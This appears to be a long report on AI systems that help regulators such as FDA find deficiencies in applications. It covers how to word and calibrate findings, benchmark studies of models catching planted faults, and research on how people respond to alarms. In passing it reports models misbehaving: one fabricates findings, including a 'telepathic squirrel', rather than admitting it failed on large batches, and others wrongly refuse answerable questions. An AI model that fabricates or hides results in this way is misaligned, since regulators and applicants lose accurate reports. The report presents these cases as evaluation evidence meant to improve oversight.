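Its status since then is unclear. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA* reports that FDA listed none of its AI uses as retired in 2025, so the agency had probably not formally dropped it. Staff may also get similar help from the general-purpose AI agents that FDA introduced in December 2025 for work including premarket review (Mendez, 2025, *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees*).

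A tool of this kind could check whether a letter contains the four elements, but a well-written false alarm would still pass, because the letter alone doesn't show that the "missing" report is in Appendix C.

### Grades of deficiency and the limit on requests

FDA sorts the issues staff may raise into three grades. Major deficiencies would rule out a favorable decision. Minor deficiencies have a straightforward solution, but the applicant still has to address them to meet a regulatory requirement or to avoid problems such as misleading labeling. Additional considerations are suggestions, and the applicant need not reply to them.

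The supervisor who reviews a letter checks that each deficiency is relevant to the decision and has the four elements. The supervisor should also read all the deficiencies together and check whether each request is still appropriate. An AI reviewer that produces findings one at a time also needs to check them together at the end, because one bench test may be enough for two flags that each require one.

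The letter may request only the "minimum required information" that supports FDA's decision, under the "least burdensome" provisions that Congress added to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1997 and has amended since. For some devices, FDA decides whether there is reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. For many others, it decides whether the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate.

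The same provisions don't change the standards for approval. If a necessary test is expensive, an AI reviewer should keep the flag and look for a cheaper way to get the same assurance, such as bench testing in place of a clinical study. FDA may, however, accept more uncertainty when a device's probable benefits are high or its probable risks are low.

For devices that need full premarket approval, FDA commits in the draft goals to base a major deficiency letter on a complete review and to list every deficiency in it. Later deficiencies may concern only what the applicant sends in reply, unless staff find an important new issue affecting safety or effectiveness. An AI reviewer is most useful before the first letter, because later flags must meet a stricter test.

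### Was the puncture-rate flag a false alarm?

The applicant in this example left out a required test of its handpiece's puncture rate. In the model letter, the regulator asks for bench data showing that the rate stays within the device's stated range of 8 to 12 Hz, preferably from a worst-case set-up. The applicant replied that the results for its own predicate still applied because the changes since then had not affected the rate.

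Whether the flag was right depends on when the applicant gave that explanation. If it first appeared in the reply, the flag was right, because the original submission had a gap that the reply filled.

The flag was a false alarm if the explanation was already in the file. The case is harder to judge if the explanation was missing but the AI reviewer could search FDA's records of the predicate. A good reviewer would then have found the old results, compared the two devices, and asked only for confirmation that the changes made no difference. But if one of the changes could alter the puncture rate, the AI reviewer was right to raise the flag, and the applicant's answer was wrong.

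The request is easier to criticise than the flag because it asks only for new data. FDA's fourth element calls for alternatives where they exist, and the reviewer could have added a sentence inviting the applicant to explain why its earlier results still applied. This applicant thought of that option itself, but a small firm filing its first application might have paid for a test instead.

An agency scoring an AI reviewer should therefore score the flag and the request separately. The flag is right if the file, when the AI read it, lacked something needed for the decision. The request is right if it asks for no more than would fill that gap.

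### A form for AI findings

The four elements were designed for letters from people who have read the file and answer to a supervisor. An AI reviewer's finding needs more, because the human reviewer has to decide whether to believe it. The finding should give the passage it relies on, where the AI looked, the rule and its legal status, the effect on the decision, how likely the finding is to be correct, how serious the problem is if so, and what would resolve it.

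The table rewrites two badly worded findings about devices in FDA's examples. The first is "The device is unsafe because nobody has tested its battery." This goes far beyond what the AI knows, which is only that it found no separate test of the detached battery. The second is "The applicant may wish to consider whether the cadaver testing could potentially be of somewhat limited relevance to certain patients." This hides a serious and nearly certain problem. The searches, confidence figures and grades in the rewrites are invented.

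| Part of the finding | Battery | Bone cement |
|---|---|---|
| Passage relied on | Page 13: the user detaches the lithium-ion battery to recharge it | Appendix C: the cadaver's bone was not osteoporotic. The proposed use includes osteoporotic bone |
| Where the AI looked | All test reports and appendices, except one scanned appendix it could not read | All test reports and appendices |
| Rule | FDA guidance on electromagnetic compatibility, Section IV.E (a recommendation) | No specific rule; the test does not cover the worst case for the proposed use |
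| Effect on the decision | Static discharge could damage the battery, which could burn a patient or interrupt treatment. The file has no evidence on the detached battery | Porous bone lets cement leak more easily, which can compress nerves or cause an embolism. The file has no evidence for these patients |
| Confidence | 95% that the file has no separate test; if so, 80% that the decision needs one | 97% that the file has no test in osteoporotic bone; if so, 90% that the decision needs one |
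| Severity if correct | Major | Major |
| What would resolve it | A test of the detached battery, or reasons why existing results cover it | A test in representative bone, or removal of that use |

Multiplying the two confidence figures in each column gives 76% for the battery and 87% for the bone cement, which are the numbers to compare with a flagging threshold. Any evidence the AI has about how likely the device is to cause harm belongs under the effect on the decision, with its own explanation.

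The AI should state its confidence and the deficiency's severity on separate lines, because a reviewer can't tell from a combined "risk score" what to do next. A 10% chance that a sterility test is invalid and a 95% chance that a page number is wrong might both be scored "medium", even though the possible invalid test needs an hour of an expert's time with the test report and the page number needs only a quick correction.

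An AI reviewer should use the agency's own severity grades, which are based on how a deficiency affects the decision rather than how frightening it sounds. A reviewer that graded every mention of death or injury as "major" would give that grade to much of a heart valve file, including parts with nothing wrong in them.

### "Not found" and "absent"

In one model deficiency in the drug manual, a company wanted approval for lower strengths of an existing drug. The regulation required either data on how the body absorbs them or a request for a waiver. FDA wrote that it "cannot locate" either one in the submission. The phrase is polite and accurate, because it reports the result of a search and leaves room for the applicant to point to the right page.

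An AI reviewer has more reasons than a person to write this way. It may have failed to read a scanned appendix, searched for the wrong term, or received only part of the file. The report may also be in an earlier submission that the application cites.

The difference between "not found" and "absent" can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of applications contain a particular report, and that the AI finds it in 90% of those. Out of 100 applications, the AI won't find the report in the 20 that lack it or in 8 that contain it. The report is therefore absent in only 20 of the 28 applications where the AI doesn't find it, or 71%. If the AI finds 99% of the reports that exist, the figure rises to 96%.

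After a partial search, the AI should write "Not found in Sections 8 to 12" and list anything it could not open. It should write "Absent from the application" only after searching the whole file with a method that the agency has tested on files known to contain battery test reports. Even then, it should not write "the applicant did not test the battery", because the applicant may have done the test and forgotten to include the report.

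If an unreadable page could settle the point, the AI should abstain and ask for a readable copy, which a human reviewer can often provide in a minute.

### Words and numbers for uncertainty

People disagree widely about what words like "likely" mean. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as Kent recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). If experts who drafted the text together disagreed this much, a human reviewer has little chance of guessing what probability an AI means by "possible deficiency".

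A glossary helps only if readers see the definitions as they read the terms. In *Verbal Probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), 924 people read statements online containing terms from the US intelligence community's official scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. Some saw the numerical range in brackets after the term, others could click to open a table or hover over the term to see the range, and a control group got no guide. With the range in brackets, participants' interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time on average, compared with 32% in the control group. The table and the hover text made no substantial difference.

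Readers also tend to take probability words to mean something closer to 50% than the writer intended. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu and colleagues, 2014) reports this effect for the UN climate panel's terms among members of the public in 24 countries. Adding numerical ranges reduced the error. If human reviewers read flags in the same way, they will take "very likely missing" too lightly and "unlikely but possible" too seriously, and the second mistake produces false alarms.

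Only Kent's colleagues were professionals reading about their own field in these studies, and regulatory staff who see the same terms every day may learn what they mean. But adding a number beside the word takes little effort, so an AI reviewer should write "very likely missing (about 95%)". Round figures are best, since few systems are precise enough to distinguish 71% from 73%.

The number also has to come from a calibrated system. Readers may trust a made-up 95% more than an honest "probably".

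### Long and fluent explanations

Readers respond to the rest of the text as well as to the stated confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these judgments with the models' internal confidence and actual accuracy. With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident still, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people estimated the answers' accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

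A plain admission of doubt can also change what people do. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

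Both experiments tested members of the public on general questions. A regulator's reviewer has the file, relevant training and more time, although experts also accept wrong flags. The results support a short finding that puts the evidence first, with any longer reasoning available on request. If an AI reviewer writes three paragraphs for a weak flag and one line for a strong one, people may trust the weak one more.

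They don't support hedging every finding. Words like "may" and "potentially" help distinguish weak findings from strong ones only if the AI doesn't attach them to all findings.

### Cheaper ways to ask

A false alarm burdens the applicant less when the agency raises it by phone or email, in FDA's "interactive review", than in a formal letter, because the review continues. If the burden of a mistaken email is set at 4, instead of the 20 assumed earlier for a letter, the threshold for flagging a deficiency falls from about 17% to 4/104, or about 4%.

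FDA generally uses interactive review for minor deficiencies and additional considerations, so staff can't replace every deficiency letter with an email. But much of an AI reviewer's uncertainty is about where information is in the file. "Is there a separate battery test in another section?" is a small question, even if a missing test would be a major deficiency. If the answer is no, staff can send the letter with more confidence. FDA plans to have an online channel for informal exchanges that keeps a record of each one by September 2029.

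Twenty mistaken emails at 4 each burden the applicant as much as four mistaken letters. Staff also have to check each question before it goes out.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's formal requests for additional information typically take 60 to 90 days per cycle, according to *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026). The agency already has some lighter methods, including audits and a short request to confirm a simple fact. The paper proposes that the agency and the applicant each run an AI agent, and that the two agents exchange informal questions and answers before the agency sends a formal request. A shared host would record every message on the official docket. The agency's agent could draft a formal request, but a named person would have to sign it before it went out.

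The system was demonstrated in a mock review of fault-detection software for a sodium test facility. In one exchange, the agency's agent asked for the software's alarm settings and then for evidence that they worked. The two rounds took less than two minutes in total. In another exchange, two rounds of questions about software testing revealed that the formal test reports were incomplete and lacked an independent quality review. The agent then drafted a formal request and stopped for human approval.

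Dave and colleagues estimate that their system would cut the cost of handling information requests for one reactor design from $89 million to between $21 million and $44 million, a saving of 50% to 77%, and reduce the time from 42 months to 15. These figures come from a model, not from the demonstration. The model assumes 4,000 requests, each taking an average of 89 hours at $250 an hour. The researchers estimated the share of work that AI would replace, drawing on studies of AI in other kinds of office work. The table gives their middle scenario.

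| Type of question | Share of requests | Cost now | Labor replaced by AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine facts | 12% | $0.2 million | 95% | $0.2 million |
| Standard analysis | 24% | $2.9 million | 85% | $2.4 million |
| Complex engineering | 57% | $68.4 million | 72% | $48.8 million |
| New methods | 7% | $17.5 million | 55% | $9.5 million |

Simple questions like the one about alarm settings account for very little of the saving. Even if AI did all the routine and standard work for free, the cost would fall by only about $3 million, or 3%. The rest of the saving depends on AI doing most of the work on difficult engineering questions, which the demonstration did not test.

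The model may also overstate the value of the shared channel. In the middle scenario, separate AI tools for each side would bring the cost down to $64 million, compared with $28 million for the shared system. Dave and colleagues attribute the difference to the slow formal exchange between the two organisations. But they also assume that AI replaces more labor in the shared system, for example 72% of the work on complex questions instead of 40%. With the same replacement rates, the cost with separate tools would be about $43 million. So about $21 million of the $36 million difference comes from the assumed rates, and about $15 million from the channel itself.

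The $28 million covers only the handling of information requests, so the $89 million baseline is a fairer comparison than the $500 million that the company NuScale spent on its whole design application. In conference slides, Dave compares the $28 million with the $500 million, which makes the saving look like 94%.

Asking informally first makes sense regardless of these totals, because a mistaken question does much less harm if it takes two minutes to answer than if it takes two months. An AI reviewer can therefore ask informally about weaker suspicions.

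A quick answer may close a real deficiency. The applicant's agent could give a fluent but wrong reply, and the agency's agent could accept it without a person ever reading it. Dave and colleagues acknowledge that recording every message does not make the messages true: "a signed hallucination is a permanent hallucination." They would require binding statements to cite a source that a reviewer can trace. An agency should apply the same rule to informal answers and keep a flag open until the AI reviewer or a person has checked the cited document.

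## Tests of AI reviewers on documents with known faults

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model, CriticGPT, to find bugs in code. They found that critics that caught more real bugs also reported more bugs that did not exist.

A test that counts only the faults found will favor a system that flags everything. Researchers can measure both false alarms and missed faults if they know the right answers beforehand, either because experts have marked every item or because the researchers planted the faults themselves. The scores go out of date quickly, since most of the models tested already have successors.

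### Engineering requirements, criterion by criterion

In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), Shefa, Salado and colleagues tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, on engineering requirements (statements of what a system must do). The main set had 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Three members of the team first judged each requirement against criteria from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, and agreed on an answer key. This gave 117 yes-or-no items, about 26% of them faulty. Each model judged the whole set 100 times.

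Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, found a median of 33% of the faults and raised false alarms on 11% of the sound items, with a precision of 48%. GPT-5, from August 2025, found 47% of the faults but raised false alarms on 24% of the sound items, with a precision of 39%. (The paper's abstract gives the 47% and the 11% as one model's results.) Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.5, released eight months after GPT-5, found only 30% of the faults.

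The choice between the two leading models depends on how an agency weighs missed problems against false alarms. Switching from Opus 4.7 to GPT-5 adds about 4 correct flags and 11 false alarms, so about 26% of the extra flags are right. That is above the 17% threshold for a letter in the earlier example, so GPT-5 is the better choice in that case, despite its lower precision.

The table gives Opus 4.7's median error rates for each criterion. The counts of faulty requirements follow from the published rates.

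| Criterion | A requirement fails if it... | Faulty, of 13 | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | serves no need | 1 | 100% | 17% |
| Correct | misstates the need behind it | 9 | 89% | 0% |
| Appropriate | has the wrong level of detail | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| Complete | leaves out something essential | 2 | 50% | 9% |
| Singular | combines several requirements | 2 | 50% | 18% |
| Unambiguous | has more than one possible meaning | 4 | 50% | 33% |
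| Conforming | breaks the standard style or pattern | 10 | 50% | 67% |

The 100% miss rate for necessity comes from only one unnecessary requirement, which the model missed 100 times. The result for correctness is more worrying, because there were nine faults and the model typically found one. To judge correctness, the model had to compare each requirement with the project description, much as a device reviewer has to compare a test with the proposed use. The 67% false alarm rate for conformity also comes from a small sample, because only three requirements conformed.

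Shefa and colleagues repeated the test on 20 requirements that engineering students had written in 20 minutes. GPT-5's precision rose from 39% to 97%. The published scores imply that about 58% of the items in this set were faulty. This higher share of faulty items would by itself have raised precision to about 73%. The rest of the gain came from GPT-5 wrongly flagging only 3% of sound items, down from 24%. A vendor that demonstrates its product on badly written documents will therefore get higher precision than it would on better ones.

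The results also varied from run to run. With identical instructions, Opus 4.7 found between 13% and 50% of the faults. Lowering the randomness setting on another model, GPT-5.4, did not remove this variation. An agency that runs an AI reviewer only once on an application cannot tell whether that run found many of the faults or few.

A well-designed system could probably do better than these figures suggest, since the models received one plain prompt with no worked examples. The test set was also small, and the scoring did not account for how serious each fault was.

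### Missing information

Readers of a published clinical trial, like reviewers of an application, can judge only what the authors reported. He, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, tested 16 models on CONSORT, a checklist of what a report of a randomised trial should contain. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. Pairs of trained methodologists judged 150 published trials on 37 items each, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. They classed 70% of the 5,550 items as compliant, 15% as non-compliant and 15% as not applicable.

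He and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into a number between 0 and 1 that is low if either is low. The top models scored nearly 0.89 at recognising compliant items, but none scored above 0.385 on non-compliant ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 80.6% of all items correctly, but answering "compliant" every time would have scored 70%.

F1 doesn't show whether a model's errors are mainly false alarms or misses. A model can score 0.385 by finding 90% of the failures with only 24% of its flags correct, or by finding 24% of the failures with no false alarms. In this test the models erred more towards misses than false alarms, because they tended to call items compliant. The instructions may have contributed, since each model listed only the non-compliant and inapplicable items, and anything it skipped counted as compliant.

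The models' most frequent systematic error was misjudging omissions. When an article did not mention any change to the trial's methods, they often classed that item as not applicable, whereas the methodologists classed it as non-compliant because the checklist expects a statement either way. As with the burden of proof, an AI reviewer has to know when an omission counts against the applicant. Models also took a description of how researchers had generated the random sequence as evidence that they had hidden it from the staff enrolling patients, which is a separate safeguard. He and colleagues gave the models no figures or tables, which might have contained some of the information.

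Omissions were also the hardest faults to catch in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026). Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven that every system missed were all pieces of information Litvak had deleted. Using several systems therefore looks like a good way to reduce misses, but it also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

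Giving a model too much to read at once can be worse than using a weak model. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find errors they had planted in 60 documents. It found 50% of the errors when it read one document at a time, 60% in small batches and 2.8% in large ones. Instead of reporting that it had failed to process the large batches, it invented findings, including a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the documents. A simple program that checks whether each quoted passage appears in the file would catch findings like these before a person has to read them.

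### Questions the document cannot answer

An AI reviewer should abstain when the file doesn't settle a question. Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026), a team that included FDA staff, tested whether models do this in *FDARxBench*, using 17,223 questions about 700 drug labels. They made 3,935 of the questions unanswerable by inserting a medical term that does not appear in the label. Ten models, the newest from early 2026, received the full label with each question.

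On average, the models abstained on 97% of the unanswerable questions. They also wrongly abstained on 17% of the questions whose answer was in one section of the label and 28% of those that required two sections. GPT-5.2 abstained on 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 21% of the one-section questions and 37% of the two-section ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly abstained least often, on 11% and 17%, but it answered 23% of the unanswerable questions. General ability is evidently a poor guide to how well a model abstains, since Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did well on both counts. It abstained on 98% of the unanswerable questions, and wrongly abstained on 13% of the one-section questions and 18% of the two-section ones.

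A wrong refusal becomes a false alarm if the AI reviewer raises a flag whenever it concludes that the label lacks the information. Suppose again that 80% of applications contain a particular piece of information. At GPT-5.2's rates for one-section questions, only 54% of the model's answers that the information is absent would be correct.

The unanswerable questions were probably easier than real ones, because a word search is enough to show that a term is absent. A human reviewer more often faces a document that covers the right subject inadequately, as with the bone cement test in healthy bone. A language model wrote most of the questions, and FDA reviewers rated a sample of 50 for relevance.

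### Flaws in clinical prediction models

Some applications require a regulator to judge a computer model without seeing how it works. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict how patients would fare after six months. They made three flawed copies of each, giving 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones. A flawed copy underestimated the risk for one group of patients, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a particular age.

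GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only enter invented patients and see the model's predictions for them. The prompt described the three kinds of problem without mentioning that anyone had planted them.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 24 independent cases, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%.

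Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of its reports, and 655 (60%) failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. To pass, a jump or a subgroup error had to measure at least 0.25 on the log-odds scale, compared with 1.0 for the planted ones. In 412 of the failures, Liu and Yang later found that the effect was real but smaller than 0.25. In 79 it held for only some patients, and in 164 they could not find it in the model.

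Astra's precision was 40% if only effects that passed the test count, and 85% if every real effect counts. Most of the disputed reports were true but perhaps immaterial, so an agency would have to decide how small an effect it cares about to know which figure is right.

The order in which the reports listed problems was much more useful for flawed models than for clean ones. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful audits of flawed models. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, and in 11 of them the first problem listed did not exist.

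Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program for the task. It found all 24 flaws, and none of its reports failed the test, but they knew which flaws to look for and gave the program a list of risk factors. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), fixed rules found all 27 defects planted in medical manuscripts and raised no false alarms on the clean versions, while a language model with one general prompt found 11. An agency should probably use fixed rules for faults it can describe precisely and keep the AI reviewer for faults that nobody has listed.

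Some systems have the opposite problem to Astra's and report too few of the errors they notice. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a system that keeps a log while it reviews scientific papers. It caught 27% of the planted errors in 115 papers, more than any system it was compared with. It logged some of the others but left them out of the final review. A lower flagging threshold might recover those, with some more false alarms, but it would not recover errors the system never noticed.

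### Rules that are no longer in force

An applicant can quote a standard accurately and still be wrong if a newer one has replaced it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether AI judges detect this error. They used internet technical standards instead of laws because the publisher keeps an exact register of which standard replaced which.

For each of 48 replacements, Shah and colleagues wrote an answer that wrongly cited the old standard as current. To measure false alarms, they also wrote three kinds of correct answer. One cited the new standard, another cited the old standard as of a date before its replacement, and the third cited an old standard that a newer one had updated without replacing. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both documents. They had to infer any replacement, because Shah and colleagues removed sentences announcing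 one from the abstracts.

When the judges also received the correct register entry, each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong citations, which is no better than a simple lookup. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the register, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught, and how many of the 48 updated standards it wrongly called replaced.

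| | Caught: no register | Caught: damaged register | Caught: damaged register with a warning | False alarms: no register | False alarms: damaged register | False alarms: with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Every judge did worse with the damaged register than with no register, and most of the misses came without any comment. Changing the entry from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" helped little. A warning that the register was incomplete brought three judges back to about their original catch rate, but their false alarms also returned. These judges seem to have switched from relying on the register to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other.

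Such a warning is worthwhile only if the register omits enough replacements to justify the extra false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 caught 14 more of the 24 missing entries but raised 8 more false alarms on the 48 updated standards. If applicants cite replaced and updated standards equally often, and a miss again counts as 100 and a false alarm as 20, the warning is worthwhile only when the register omits more than about 6% of replacements.

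Shah and colleagues also tried letting the judges report a conflict between the register and the texts. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 missing entries, while the other three rarely or never did. An agency can provide this option with little effort, and when a conflict is reported, a human reviewer at least knows where to look.

In an earlier pilot, a model called Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 wrong citations. It also objected to 43 of the 48 correct answers, which cited the same standards at a time when they were still in force. Without the correct answers, the pilot would not have shown that the model was objecting to old documents whether or not anything had replaced them.

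These results may not carry over to law. New internet standards usually repeat much of the text they replace, while an amendment to a regulation may look nothing like the original and may change only one clause. Shah and colleagues tried a case study on Indian rules for rooftop solar power, but its answer key failed their quality checks.

### Is the answer key right?

Most of these tests count a flag as a false alarm if it doesn't match the answer key. This overstates the AI's false alarms if it flags real errors that the key leaves out.

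*Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, July 2026) shows how large the effect can be. Selvam and Ghosh changed one fact in a set of source passages, such as turning a 48% rise in attendance at basketball games into 35%, and had language models answer questions from the altered passages. Three models (GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) then checked the answers against the original passages for any factual error, but the key recorded only whether an answer had repeated the altered fact.

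Measured against that key, the checkers raised 1,139 correct flags and 209 false alarms and missed 232 errors, which gives a sensitivity of 83% and a precision of 84%. Selvam and Ghosh then had a person re-examine 25 of the apparent false alarms, who confirmed none of them as false alarms. In 22 cases the checker had found a different real error, in two the key was mistaken, and one case was unclear. In one of the 22, the answer avoided the altered fact but credited the US securities regulator with an accounting change that the source attributed to another body.

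The table shows what this could do to precision if the sample were typical.

| Assumption | Correct flags, of 1,348 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The key is right | 1,139 | 84% |
| 24 in 25 apparent false alarms are correct flags | 1,340 | 99% |
| 12% of apparent false alarms are genuine, the most that a sample of 25 with none can plausibly hide | 1,323 | 98% |
| As in the second row, but 2 in 23 apparently correct flags are wrong | 1,241 | 92% |

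The last row is included because the re-examination also covered 23 flags that the key counted as correct, and two of them were judged incorrect. Precision was probably well above 84%, but the sample can't provide an exact figure. One person made all the judgments, and Selvam and Ghosh chose the cases to cover different kinds of answer, not to represent all 209.

An incomplete key can also make sensitivity look too high, because a real error that nobody planted and no model flagged doesn't count as a miss. Documents that people have already approved may still contain serious errors, so they can't safely replace a key. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person who saw the report agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw no such report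 lowered the rating that much in only 6% of cases.

Before an agency raises its flagging threshold to get rid of false alarms, it should have experts re-examine a sample of them. The sample should also include some flags that match the answer key, with none of the flags labeled, so that the experts can't simply confirm the key. Otherwise the agency may suppress the AI reviewer's most useful findings, which are the problems its own staff overlooked.

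### From planted faults to real applications

Planted faults are sometimes easier to find than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI review of scientific papers, a language model wrote contradictions and inserted them into the text. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit coherently with the sentences around them. An AI reviewer could notice the poor fit without understanding the contradiction.

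McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs, and these were harder for people to find than natural bugs. The contractors had to check that an AI critic sometimes missed each bug they inserted, while a person had already caught each natural bug in the comparison. A score on planted faults can therefore be too high or too low, depending on who planted them and how.

The share of faulty documents in a test is also artificial. Three-quarters of the models that Astra audited were flawed, and the first problem it reported was the planted flaw about 73% of the time. If only one model in ten were flawed and Astra behaved the same way, that figure would fall to about 11%. An agency can correct for this using its own share of faulty documents, but only roughly, because specificity also depends on what the system reads, as GPT-5's results on the two sets of requirements show.

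Few of these tests score materiality. Most record only whether each fault was found, so an AI reviewer could score 90% by catching every wrong page number while missing every invalid sterility test. Staff could easily improve the tests by using FDA's grades to label each planted fault as major or minor and reporting the misses separately for each label. They could also leave harmless oddities in the documents, such as an acceptable departure from guidance, and count how many the AI reviewer flags.

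Planted faults are more reliable for comparing two systems on the same documents, or for finding a specific weakness such as Gemini's collapse on large batches. To predict performance on real applications, an agency would do better to start with closed cases, where its letters and the applicants' replies record many natural deficiencies. It could then plant the kinds those records probably lack, especially omissions that nobody noticed at the time. This test would cover only past applications, so the agency may also want to plant faults in live work.

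## Experiments with the people who receive the flags

Even when an AI reviewer flags a real deficiency, the agency can miss it, because a human reviewer decides what to do with the flag. Psychologists have studied for decades how people respond to alarms in cockpits and control rooms, and more recently how professionals respond to advice from AI.

### Compliance and reliance

The two ways people respond to an alarm system are compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which means relaxing when it doesn't. For example, a human reviewer complies by opening Appendix C because the AI flagged it, and relies on the AI by skimming Section 9 because it flagged nothing there.

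The distinction emerged from an experiment by Meyer (2001), *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. Students controlled a simulated production process with the help of a warning light. They partly adjusted their responses to how trustworthy the light was, but kept responding to it even when it carried no information. Meyer developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

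In theory, compliance should depend on how often flags are right, and reliance on how often the absence of a flag is right. The two rates can differ greatly. In setting A of the earlier example, only 32% of the flags are right, but 99% of the unflagged items (855 of 860) have no deficiency. A sensible human reviewer would check every flag before acting on it and spend little time on the rest of the file.

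That makes the problems the AI still misses harder to catch. In the earlier formula, a reviewer working alone had a 50% chance of finding a problem worth 100, so a correct flag gained 50. If the same reviewer checks less carefully when the AI flags nothing, and finds only 30% of the unflagged problems, a correct flag gains 70 and the threshold for a note falls from about 6% to 4%.

Too much compliance and too much reliance are both forms of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine despite evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls the resulting mistakes errors of commission when people follow wrong advice and errors of omission when they overlook a problem the machine didn't flag.

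### Do false alarms do more damage than misses?

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Half of the 80 trials contained a failure. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm missed 32 of the 40 failures, and a fourth group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

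| Alarm | Average time to report a failure | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| 32 misses | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |
| 32 false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |

The students with the false alarms did worse than those with no alarm, even though their alarm sounded for every real failure. While the alarm was silent, they also followed the joystick target less well than the perfect-alarm group, which suggests they were checking the gauge unnecessarily. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduced only reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and lose trust in the whole system.

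The ranking may not hold for a regulator. The students saw after each trial whether they had been right, and those with the miss-prone alarm watched the gauge so closely that they overlooked only 5% of the failures the alarm missed. A human reviewer may not find out for years that the AI missed something in a 2,000-page file, and so has less reason to watch for it. Lower reliance is also partly a benefit if the AI does miss things, because someone is still reading the unflagged sections. For a regulator too, a false alarm does harm beyond the minutes spent checking it, because it affects how people treat the next correct flag.

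*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants. When half or fewer of the alarms were right and participants had no way to check them, most ignored a substantial share. Participants ignored far fewer when they could check the underlying data, even when checking took more effort, although a heavier workload changed this result.

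People sometimes ignore alarms by "probability matching", which means acting on about the same share of alarms as they expect to be right. The strategy is poor because if 30 of 100 flags are right and a reviewer acts on 30 at random, only about 9 of those will be right, and the reviewer will dismiss the other 21 real deficiencies. This is a strong practical reason to put the page and passage in every flag, so that the reviewer can check it instead of guessing.

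### Graded alarms

Sorkin and colleagues proposed in 1988 that an alarm should show how likely it is to be right, instead of only sounding or staying silent. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested this in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. While doing arithmetic, 44 students had to decide whether to repair containers in a simulated chemical plant, and they couldn't check the alerts. The study compared three alarm systems, which each raised 68 alerts per 100 containers but divided them into one, two or three grades. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on how often each grade was right.

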